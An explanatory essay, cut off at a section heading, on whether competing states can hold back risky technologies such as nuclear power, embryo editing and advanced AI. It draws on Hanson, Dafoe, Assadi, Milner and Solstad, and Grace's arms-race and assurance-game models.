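# Rivalry between states and convergence among their leaders: can risky technologies still be held back?

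## The question: can rival states hold a technology back?

Governments sometimes decline to develop or use a technology that would bring them money or power, usually because they or their citizens think it dangerous or wrong. No higher authority makes them decline, and a state that holds back has no guarantee that its rivals will do the same. How much restraint competing states can manage is an old question in international relations, and people worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up again. The economist Robin Hanson presented the difficulty as a puzzle in his blog post *The World Forager Elite* (2020).

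Hanson had just reviewed *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which blames a change in American attitudes, and the regulation that followed, for killing off nuclear power and much of aviation. He thought this explanation was incomplete. The world has many dozens of nations, so if one regulates an industry out of existence, another should take it up, and more eagerly because it has one less competitor. Mostly this did not happen, and Hanson asked, "Why would regulatory choices be so strongly correlated across nations?"

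Nuclear power alone would not be very puzzling. Hanson allowed that it is closely related to nuclear weapons, so the major powers may have pressured other countries, and that it needs such large investments that few countries could have chosen a different policy. But he saw the same uniformity where neither explanation seemed to apply. Nearly every country copied the American decision to nationalize the radio spectrum. China did not defy the consensus against human cloning, though many people had speculated that it would. In early 2020, public health authorities around the world dropped their usual approach to a new virus and adopted lockdowns and masks at about the same time. These cases are not equally relevant to the puzzle. A country that copies a poor rule about radio licences loses some money, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon that its neighbour may build.

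One answer is that rivalry defeats restraint wherever the stakes are high. A state that gives up a useful technology becomes weaker or poorer than one that does not, so eventually some state goes ahead, and fear of this pushes others to go first. People who hold this view can accept most of Hanson's list and reply that little of it mattered to anyone's power. In the AI debate, the argument is often made as a warning. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, roughly paraphrases the blogger Scott Alexander's version as "Do you want to lose an arms race?" The argument is that if the United States slows down, less careful people elsewhere will develop the technology first.

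The other answer is that leaders across the world listen to much the same opinion and hold back together. This is Hanson's own solution, and in a later post, *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he writes, "World policies converge, even without a world government." He thinks many of the shared policies are bad. Grace has the opposite sympathies and would like to see more caution about AI, but also reports that countries with quite different cultures have ended up with similar approaches to several risky technologies.

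### Four terms

International anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. When two companies in the same country dispute a contract, a court can rule on it and send bailiffs to enforce the ruling. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then tested a bomb in 2006, other states could impose sanctions, but no court or police force could make it stop. States with no common ruler still trade with each other and sign treaties, many of which they keep, so anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos.

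Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology, or to do so more slowly, even though someone expects to gain from it. One of Grace's examples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Plenty of people stood to gain from a vaccine, so this counts as restraint, whether or not it was wise. Nobody builds machines for spreading caviar on roads, another of Grace's examples, but that isn't restraint because nobody expects to gain from them.

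Others define the term more narrowly. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed other people. This excludes a government that holds back because it fears for itself. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, reserves the term in *Paths Untaken* (2022) for withholding a technology indefinitely, and treats delay as something milder. The broader definition suits this question better, because a thirty-year delay in a competitive world also needs explaining.

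Elites, who need not be wealthy, are the officials, experts, executives and commentators whose shared opinion governments are reluctant to defy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, in the hope of protecting them from HIV. Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other prominent scientists responded with an article in *Nature* that called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025), a comparison of Chinese, American and British rules. The article bound no government, but a health ministry that licensed such a pregnancy the following year would have had to justify going against the scientists' advice.

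In *Introduction: Cross-national policy convergence*, the political scientist Christoph Knill (2005) defines policy convergence as policies in different countries becoming more alike, whatever the cause. Countries may face the same problem and independently arrive at the same response. A stronger state may force a policy on weaker ones, or governments may bind themselves through international law. Competition for trade and investment can also make rules more alike, as can officials and experts talking, learning from each other and copying. Policy diffusion is a process in which one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. Convergence can happen without diffusion, so the fact that countries have the same policy does not show how they came to have it.

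Such a map exists for heritable genome editing, the kind He Jiankui attempted. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. The survey shows that policies were similar at one point in time, but convergence strictly means that they were becoming more similar. China provides some evidence of that change. Its authorities imprisoned He, and a later Chinese guideline forbids editing embryos for reproduction, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* describes.

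### What holding back can mean

People who argue about whether a technology "can be stopped" often mean different things by it. A ban is only one way to hold a technology back. Grace uses "slowing" to include a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to a category of work until there is strong reason to think it is safe. None of these has to be permanent, and the first two don't require a ban.

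American nuclear power shows how much a technology can be slowed without a ban. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s, and no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Jeffrey Heninger, who has researched such cases for AI Impacts, describes this history in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023) and attributes it to safety rules that grew stricter step by step until new plants were no longer profitable. How much the rules were to blame is debatable.

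Restraint in development also differs from restraint in use. The same survey on genome editing found far less agreement about laboratory research on edited embryos that nobody intends to implant. Dalhousie University (2020), where Baylis works, reports that of the 96 countries, 23 prohibited this research, 11 expressly permitted it, 56 had no policy on it and six had unclear policies. Most of these governments had therefore banned the final step without banning the research that leads to it. That research has continued, and Undark (2026) reports that the editing tools have kept improving. If a state restrains only use, breaking ranks may become easier and safer over the years than it was when everyone agreed to wait.

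Some companies would like a state to do just that. A startup called Preventive has been looking for places that allow embryo editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically engineered babies are banned*. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics in New York hopes to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Neither company is a defector, which here means a state that goes ahead with a technology while the others hold back. But their plans are evidence that somebody expects to gain from embryo editing, and so that the bans are holding something back.

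For Hanson's puzzle, the most important distinction is between restraint that governments negotiate and restraint that they arrive at separately. When governments negotiate, each side promises something in return for the other's promise, and each then has to worry about cheating. Maas lists the American programme of weather modification in the Vietnam War among the technologies that treaties helped to end. In unnegotiated restraint, each government makes its own rule for its own reasons, or because it has noticed what the others are doing, and the rules happen to match.

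Grace thinks that discussions of AI neglect this second possibility because people take "coordination" to mean a worldwide treaty that every party is tempted to break. She gives everyday examples of coordination without a treaty. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, since hardly anyone wants to. Almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street, even those who find it more handsome than modern clothes, because it would look odd. These examples show that a lack of treaties is poor evidence of a lack of coordination. They cannot settle whether governments choosing technologies behave anything like people choosing clothes, which a believer in rivalry would dispute.

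Real cases often mix negotiated and unnegotiated restraint. Grace cites genetic manipulation of humans as a technology that countries have left alone "without explicit coordination", and no worldwide treaty forbids it. But a number of European states are bound by a 1997 Council of Europe convention, one of the international treaties that Baylis and colleagues counted among their policy documents. The United States, China and Britain are not parties to the convention and prohibit the practice anyway. Their restraint can fairly be called unnegotiated, though the term is only partly accurate for some of the other countries.

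### Why forecasters need an answer

Suppose that experts come to see a new technology as dangerous, that thirty states could build it, and that each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If they all follow a single opinion, so that either everyone refuses or nobody does, the chance is 90%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the difference Hanson was pointing to when he asked about correlation. Rivalry lowers the 4% figure further, because each refusal increases the gain to any state that goes ahead.

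A forecaster who believes in rivalry will therefore ask who can build the technology, what it would be worth to them and whether anyone could catch them doing it. One who believes in convergence will pay more attention to what officials and experts are saying to each other, and much less to the number of countries. The first would advise a country that restricting a technology early gives up its lead, while the second would say that the country may be writing the rule others copy. Hanson added a supporting point from the economist John Nye, that only a few nations can pursue a technology in its early years, and regulators elsewhere may later be reluctant to depart from the standards those few have set.

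The odds also depend on which outcome is being forecast. All thirty states must refuse if nobody is to have the technology, but fewer refusals can slow progress considerably. Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, it typically does not re-form in another country. Copying a finished technology is much easier. If this is right, a few leading countries could delay an invention for everyone but would have far more trouble stopping its spread once it existed.

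Heninger told the nuclear story to correct forecasters' habit of overlooking undramatic outcomes. Someone in 1978 who learned that no American reactor started after that year would come into service until 2023 would probably have guessed at a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, there was ordinary regulation of one industry while the rest of the economy carried on. Heninger wants forecasters to give more weight to a similarly dull future for AI. By Heninger's own account, most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, so it is little help in judging whether anyone could hold a technology back for a thousand.

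Past cases of restraint are hard to count. Maas points out that everyone remembers the weapons that states built, while the ones they dropped are barely recorded, if at all. People also tend to decide afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. Both tendencies make restraint look rarer than it was. It is just as easy to make restraint look too common. A reader of Heninger's post complained that it listed technologies that societies had managed to stop but left out the ones they had tried and failed to stop, which tended to be cheap and easy to pursue in secret.

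That complaint suggests that the two answers may each be right about different technologies. Shared opinion might be enough to hold a technology back when the gains from defecting are modest or slow, but not when a rival could use the technology to win a war. Maas names some features that seem to have helped states hold back on their own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds these weaker or missing for AI. Heninger replies, in effect, that AI has other helpful features. Only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and the computing power that leading models need is expensive and easy to track.

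## Why rivalry between states is expected to defeat restraint

It puzzled Hanson that so many countries left the same technologies alone, because he expected at least one of them to break ranks. That expectation comes from a familiar argument in international relations, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No authority above states can enforce the promises they make to each other.
2. Some technologies give military or economic power to the states that adopt them.
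3. Stronger states eventually conquer, coerce or outgrow the states that fall behind.
4. So states will adopt the technologies that confer power, even if all of them would prefer a world in which nobody had.

If the argument works, it applies even to careful governments that all fear the same technology, and does not depend on greedy or short-sighted leaders. This makes the argument discouraging, but it also means that its premises need strong support.

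The first premise is close to a definition of anarchy. In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind, writes that under anarchy everyone's last resort is force, and that this creates a security dilemma: one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe, and they arm as well. Agreeing about the goal may not help. Governments agree that nuclear war would be terrible, but they have still not cut the world's arsenal to a few hundred warheads.

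Without an enforcer, states face what economists call a commitment problem, in which neither side can bind its future self. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide what they are disputing 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the first country would then be stronger than before, and nothing would stop it from making new demands. Knowing this, the second might prefer to fight now. A state that gives up a powerful technology takes a similar risk, because if its rival cheats, it may by then be too weak to respond.

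States can still punish each other for breaking promises by withdrawing things they value, so promises are not worthless. Assadi mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any country it finds trying to build a bomb. So the first premise is true, but by itself it only shows that restraint is fragile.

The second premise is true of some technologies and false of others. Dafoe argues that a state can hardly be a great power without mature versions of the most important general-purpose technologies, a class that includes steam engines, electricity and computers. He points out that early versions can look harmless and not very useful, like a cumbersome printing press or a slow prototype railway, and that the large effects come after several generations of improvement. A government that holds back early may therefore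 notice no loss for years. The rivalry argument also gives little reason to expect defectors when a technology confers no such power, as with a strep A vaccine.

### What happens to states that fall behind

Dafoe's main example for the third premise is Japan. In a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes how the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. This suited a feudal society with samurai at the top, and the arrangement lasted roughly 200 years. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up guns, but it did not keep pace with Western weapons.

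In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in steamships to open Japan to trade. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore and handed over white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that came out of it sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

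The case supports the premise, since Japan's choice lasted only until someone with better weapons decided to overrule it. But it lasted 200 years, which could encourage anyone who hopes to delay a dangerous technology by thirty. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to fall behind.

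Few states today face a threat like Perry's ships. Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not plan its cities with a French invasion in mind. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but said that a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

Dafoe also offered a British example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept small local power systems for a long time, partly because they suited its idea of democracy, until they became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. Dafoe placed the change around the Second World War, but Parliament had already set up the body that built the grid in 1926, so the example is better evidence of pressure from costs than from war.

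Such economic pressure is real but much gentler than conquest. A country can grow more slowly than its neighbours for decades and remain independent. Even a very poor one can make itself hard to attack. Assadi notes that North Korea has far more political influence than its tiny economy would suggest, because it has nuclear weapons and could destroy much of Seoul with artillery. North Korea did this by building the kind of weapon that other states wanted it to give up, so it is a poor example of restraint. But its case does suggest that a state can survive falling behind in most things if it keeps up in the few that decide wars. The third premise is therefore strong for those few technologies and fairly weak for the rest.

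### How the pressure reaches governments

Even if all three premises hold, a government has to notice the pressure and respond to it, or suffer the consequences. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz described two mechanisms that make states behave alike.

Competition is one reason rivalry between states is expected to defeat restraint. States that do what works prosper, and the others copy them or suffer for failing to. Waltz took this idea from economics, where a firm that cannot match its rivals' costs goes bankrupt whether or not its managers understand why. He expected states to imitate the military innovations of the most capable country, so that the major powers' weapons and strategies would become much alike.

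The other is socialization. Members of a group reward each other for following its norms and mock or exclude those who don't, so newcomers learn to conform. Waltz's example was the Bolsheviks, who preached world revolution after 1917 and had no patience with diplomacy. But they soon needed deals with other governments, and within five years their foreign minister was attending conferences in formal dress and avoiding inflammatory language.

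Waltz treated competition and socialization as two parts of one process that reduces variety among states, but only competition clearly supports pessimism about restraint. Socialization makes states resemble each other without determining what they will have in common. A new state that wants to belong will want an air force if every respectable country has one, and will ban human cloning if they all ban it. Hanson's world elite is much closer to socialization than to competition. Someone could therefore accept Waltz's whole account of how states become alike and still expect states to hold a technology back.

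States rarely disappear, so competition would select among them extremely slowly if it worked only by eliminating the losers. Dafoe's answer is that leaders anticipate this selection. A government can imagine losing a war and reform itself beforehand, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel, which imitates the conditions that would destroy a bad design. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation.

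This repairs the mechanism but makes it harder to test. If leaders act on an imagined threat, a critic can say that beliefs about national greatness or capitalism drove them and that competition had little to do with it. Dafoe acknowledges this problem, which matters in practice because leaders can be wrong about a threat. Persuasion might change the mind of a government that exaggerates what it would lose by holding back, but it would not help with one that has judged its losses correctly.

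### How long a state can hold out

In 2015 Dafoe named his version of the argument military-economic adaptationism, the claim that military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions survive. He developed it in response to a dispute among people who study technology. Older writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had described technology almost as a force that carried humanity along. Later scholars studied how particular inventions, such as the bicycle, developed. They found people with competing visions who made choices and ran into dead ends, and they saw nothing inevitable about the outcome.

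Dafoe thinks the two groups were looking at different scales. A few people in a workshop can build whatever they like, but they need resources to spread their invention, and so they face economic competition. A society that organizes itself around the invention may also have to defend itself against its neighbours. Each larger scale rules out some of the choices available at the smaller one. In response to the old saying that technology merely opens a door, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

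The claim therefore has limits, mainly of scale and time. It applies best to whole societies over centuries, especially where competition is intense, and poorly to what one government does in one decade. Wars are rare from year to year, so someone who studies a single decision closely will usually see officials arguing with each other and no foreign army nearby. Over several hundred years, however, almost every society has had to fight.

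These limits are sensible, but they make the theory hard to use for forecasting. If a ban has lasted for fifty years, a defender of the theory can always reply that competition has not had enough time. To make a prediction, one has to estimate how quickly a state that holds back would lose ground and how much it could safely lose. Japan could hold back for two centuries because no one with steamships had come. If a weapon would let its owner win a war within a year, a state might be able to hold back for only a few months.

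Assadi suggests, as a plausible reading of the evidence, that competition spread farming over thousands of years. Farmers get more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers do, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

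Assadi uses "evolutionary future" for a future that resembles this past, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but it must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could. Dafoe uses a gloomier term, "value erosion", for what happens when people must give up something they care about to stay competitive. His present-day examples include privacy, equality and sustainability.

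The farming story illustrates the fourth step of the argument well, in which everyone ends up with an outcome that few of them wanted, but it is weaker evidence about modern governments. Stone Age bands could not have negotiated with the rest of the world, and presumably none of them foresaw what farming would do to their descendants' health. Assadi concedes the first point and says it limits how far anyone can extrapolate from the distant past. Governments today can at least anticipate a technology and talk to each other about it.

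### What could stop the process

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might let people choose their future despite competition. Each removes a different part of the argument that rivalry will defeat restraint.

A world government would remove the first premise. It could forbid a practice everywhere and use force against anyone who tried to profit from it. States might create one by gradually handing power to international bodies, or one state might conquer the others. But no government has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi warns that a world government could become a global tyranny with no outside rival to expose its failings.

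Strong coordination would leave states independent but make their promises dependable enough to rely on. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. They watched each other for cheating, and no outside authority had to enforce the scheme. Assadi's example of coordination among states is the successful campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

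New methods might extend this kind of success to harder cases. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that parties to an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break the rules. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have imagined "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. But rivals would have to trust the machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking nuclear warhead inspection software that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

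If defenders had a strong advantage, the third premise would no longer hold, because a state that nobody can successfully attack can ignore what its rivals do. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Japan had a weaker form of this protection until 1853.

Assadi turns the list into a calculation. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of no world government. If there is none, they see a 70% chance that strong coordination also fails to appear, and if both are missing, a 75% chance that defence will have no strong advantage. Multiplying the three gives 42%, the lowest probability this person can consistently give to an evolutionary future. These figures are invented and exclude the possibility that humanity dies out first. The true probability could be higher, because a world government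 might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation also depends on accepting that nothing outside the list would prevent such a future.

Hanson's answer to his own puzzle can fit inside the list. Assadi observes that a group has no collective action problem when all its members want the same thing and each gains exactly when the group does. Leaders who believed that a technology would hurt their own country would not need a treaty to leave it alone. The fourth step of the rivalry argument assumes instead that each state would gain by going ahead alone. That depends on the payoffs, which vary by technology. Assadi does not think the present is a safe guide, and suspects that the modern world's relative freedom from competition is temporary.

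In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a more down-to-earth version of the argument when he opposed an indefinite pause in AI development. He wrote that governments share an interest in taxing capital at a reasonably high rate, but a country that sets a low rate attracts money from all the others. Tax havens have survived repeated international efforts to eliminate them. If governments cannot stop a few countries from profiting as tax havens, they will find it far harder to stop one from building advanced AI, which could make it richer than any tax haven. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with very intrusive surveillance powers.

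The comparison with tax havens is useful because it shows that competition can defeat a shared interest even without a threat of war. But it makes restraint look harder than it is, for two reasons. A tax haven takes money from other countries at little risk to itself, whereas a country that builds a dangerous technology is exposed to its own accidents. Also, almost any small jurisdiction can pass a low-tax law, but very few can build the most advanced technologies.

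Tax havens have not stopped other countries from taxing capital, and in 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Restraint can still mostly work when some countries don't take part, unless a single holdout is enough to endanger everyone.

Barnett's strongest point may be that a ban would weaken over time as computing gets cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. He estimated that even if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress would cancel the increase, and the number of possible defectors would grow as costs fell. He still thought restraint was possible in the meantime, and in the same essay gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

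### Does more rivalry mean faster adoption?

Japan, farming and tax havens are examples that a writer can choose to suit the argument. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*, ran a more systematic test in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They suspected that rivalry between states explains why, in some periods, many countries adopt many new technologies faster at the same time.

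Milner and Solstad's theory starts from the domestic opposition that new technology usually faces. Industries that stand to lose from it lobby against it, and governments often do what they ask. Milner and Solstad cite an earlier estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. In their model, firms offer the government support for blocking a new technology, and consumers offer support for helping it spread. The government also considers the possibility of a dispute with another country, which it is more likely to win if it has adopted more of the technology.

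The extra security that a country gains from adopting slightly more of the technology is proportional to p/γ, where p is the chance of a dispute and γ measures how widely other countries vary in strength. When γ is large, most disputes are lopsided, so a little more technology would rarely change which side is weaker and backs down. A small improvement changes the outcome more often when countries are closely matched. Firms and consumers also dislike losing disputes, so a rise in p/γ weakens the firms' opposition as well as strengthening the government's reasons to adopt. The model therefore predicts faster adoption when power is spread more evenly among states.

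To test this, they used data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones. They dropped each technology once it became outdated, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not appear to be falling behind. Their main analysis has more than 82,000 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year.

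Measuring the concentration of power takes two steps. First, each state gets a score for its average share of the world total in six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. A standard formula then combines the shares:

C = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here sᵢ is the share of state i and n is the number of states. If four states each had 25%, C would be 0. If one had 70% and the other three had 10% each, C would be 0.6, and if one had 100%, C would be 1. Over the study period, the actual value of C ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

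Adoption was faster when concentration was lower. A fall of one standard deviation, about 0.04 on this scale, goes with a rise in the average rate of adoption from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. The use of a technology doubles in a little over 16 years at the lower rate and in 12 to 13 years at the higher one. This difference is larger than those Milner and Solstad found for civil war, war between states or a comparable change in how democratic a country was. The result held for major and minor powers separately, and inside and outside Europe. As one would expect if security was the motive, the difference grew by about 20% when they left out televisions and cash machines, which they assumed would be of least use in a confrontation.

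Concentration and adoption might move together by coincidence, or adoption might change the distribution of power. Milner and Solstad therefore ran Granger tests, which measure whether past values of one series help predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. They found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this shows the order of the changes but doesn't prove that concentration affects adoption.

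They add the case of Sweden, where the military motive is visible. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. It soon approved large public investments in them, although the fighting was over a thousand miles away and Sweden initially worried about the war's indirect consequences. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The military use of railways had been common knowledge for years, so a new discovery does not explain the change. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

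This is good evidence that rivalry can break down resistance to a useful technology, which is an important part of the pessimist's case. But the causal claim is less secure than the large number of observations suggests, because all countries share the same concentration figure in a given year. The study therefore has only 188 yearly figures for concentration, and they change slowly. The measure also includes resources, such as steel and energy, that depend partly on technology, although the result held when Milner and Solstad removed those two.

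The study also concerns adoption rather than invention. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so adoption is the right thing to study for explaining economic growth. But a state deciding whether to be the first to build something dangerous is in a different position. Milner and Solstad looked for a link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies and found none.

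Their data also could not have revealed much restraint. They used these twenty technologies partly because many countries had adopted them widely, so a technology that governments had agreed to leave alone would not have been included. Railways had opponents, but governments did not generally want a world without them. The study therefore tests whether rivalry overcomes resistance from groups such as canal owners and landlords, not whether it overcomes a fear that the rivals themselves share. Average adoption could rise by a third while every country continued to refuse one particular technology.

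If Milner and Solstad are right, the pressure against restraint also depends on how power is distributed, and should be weakest when a few states hold most of the power. They suggest that dominant states can then collude to keep a technology from everyone else. Their example is the Cold War, when power was very concentrated and the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their hostility, worked together to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

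## When building first pays: the race as a game

The argument that rivalry defeats restraint depends on what a state gains by building a technology while its rival holds back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how large that gain has to be. In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Grace described three small games between two players who can each build or hold back. In all three, a player gives up 1 unit to build, and each player has 10 units that it could lose.

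### From an arms race to a suicide race

In the first game, an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes everything the other side has. It gains 10 and spends 1 on building, for a net gain of 9. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses the 1 it spent. In the tables below, A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
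| A holds back | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. It gets 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and get −1, although both would have got 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people mean when they say that slowing down is too dangerous for a country. A promise to hold back gives little assurance here, because each side gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

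The "suicide race" changes one rule. If anyone builds, the technology destroys everything on both sides.

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| A holds back | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Now building never helps. A side that expects its rival to build will lose 10 anyway, and joining in only adds the cost of building. Each side can therefore hold back without trusting the other. Both can still be ruined if one builds by mistake.

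Few people are certain that advanced AI would destroy everything, so Grace added a game in which building brings disaster only half the time. Any probability p can replace her 50%. If both sides build, neither takes anything from the other. Each loses 1 by building and another 10 with probability p, for an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A lone builder also loses 1 by building, then gains 10 if there is no disaster and loses 10 if there is, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p. The side that held back loses 10 in either case, to its rival or to the disaster.

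| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1 − 10p, −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p, −10 |
| A holds back | −10, 9 − 20p | 0, 0 |

When B holds back, A gains by building only if 9 − 20p is above 0, that is, if p is below 0.45. When B builds, A gains by building too if −1 − 10p is above −10, that is, if p is below 0.9. These two thresholds divide the values of p into three ranges.

| Chance of disaster | Best reply if the other holds back | Best reply if the other builds | Game |
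|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Hold back | Build | Assurance game |
| Above 0.9 | Hold back | Hold back | Holding back is always best |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game. It has two equilibria, which are outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides build, and in the other, which both prefer, neither does.

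These thresholds come from payoffs that Grace made up for illustration, so 45% is not an estimate of a real-world threshold. She notes that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. If each side lost 90 in a disaster instead of 10, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 9%. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because once B has built, A is exposed to the disaster whether or not it builds too.

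The games also assume that two projects are no more dangerous than one. If each project instead had an independent chance p of ruining everyone, holding back would always be best when p was above about 68%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in a model where building costs nothing. The change comes when the risk of disaster, p, reaches W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post adds that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By their figures, both sides might want to keep an agreement to hold back.

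### What each side expects of the other

In the assurance range, a state has to guess what its rival will do. Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will build. If A holds back, it expects to get −10q. If it builds, it expects q(−1 − 10p) + (1 − q)(9 − 20p). Building is better when

q > (20p − 9) / (10p)

At p = 0.5, A should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will. This threshold rises to 50% at p = 0.6 and 71% at p = 0.7.

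Suppose that p is 0.5 and that each government sees a 15% chance that the other will build. Both hold back and end up with 0. If each sees a 25% chance instead, both build and end up with −6, and each feels that events have proved its suspicions right. The technology, the danger and the lack of any authority above the two governments are the same in both cases. Shared expectations can therefore decide the outcome without enforcement. These expectations might come from inspections, or from leaders on both sides listening to the same warnings. Hanson's world elite could therefore make a difference even if everything the pessimists say about anarchy is true.

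*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It argues that a race to build superintelligence would be so dangerous that states are in an assurance game, where a state has reason to defect only if the chance of its rival cooperating falls below a critical level. The more both sides would lose in a race, the lower that level is, so Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive quite imperfect monitoring. The game above supports this. If disaster meant a loss of 90, a state facing p = 0.5 would build only if it thought its rival more than 91% likely to do so.

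The margin is much smaller when the danger is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. In the forum post's model, with a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 12% risk of disaster should build if it sees at least a 19% chance that its rival will. At a 20% risk, that threshold rises to 56%. An agreement becomes possible at a 10% risk, but almost any suspicion would then break it.

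This helps with an objection that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes from the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the risk of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival might build advanced AI in secret and leave no time to respond. He is right to worry about a secret project, but the level of risk that justifies restraint depends on how likely such a project is and how bad a disaster would be, and there is no general reason for it to be above 50%.

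Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many Americans believe a race is already under way, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American policy may rest on too high a value of q. Two of them argued earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. A government that builds as a precaution may therefore create the threat it was worried about.

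### When governments disagree about the danger

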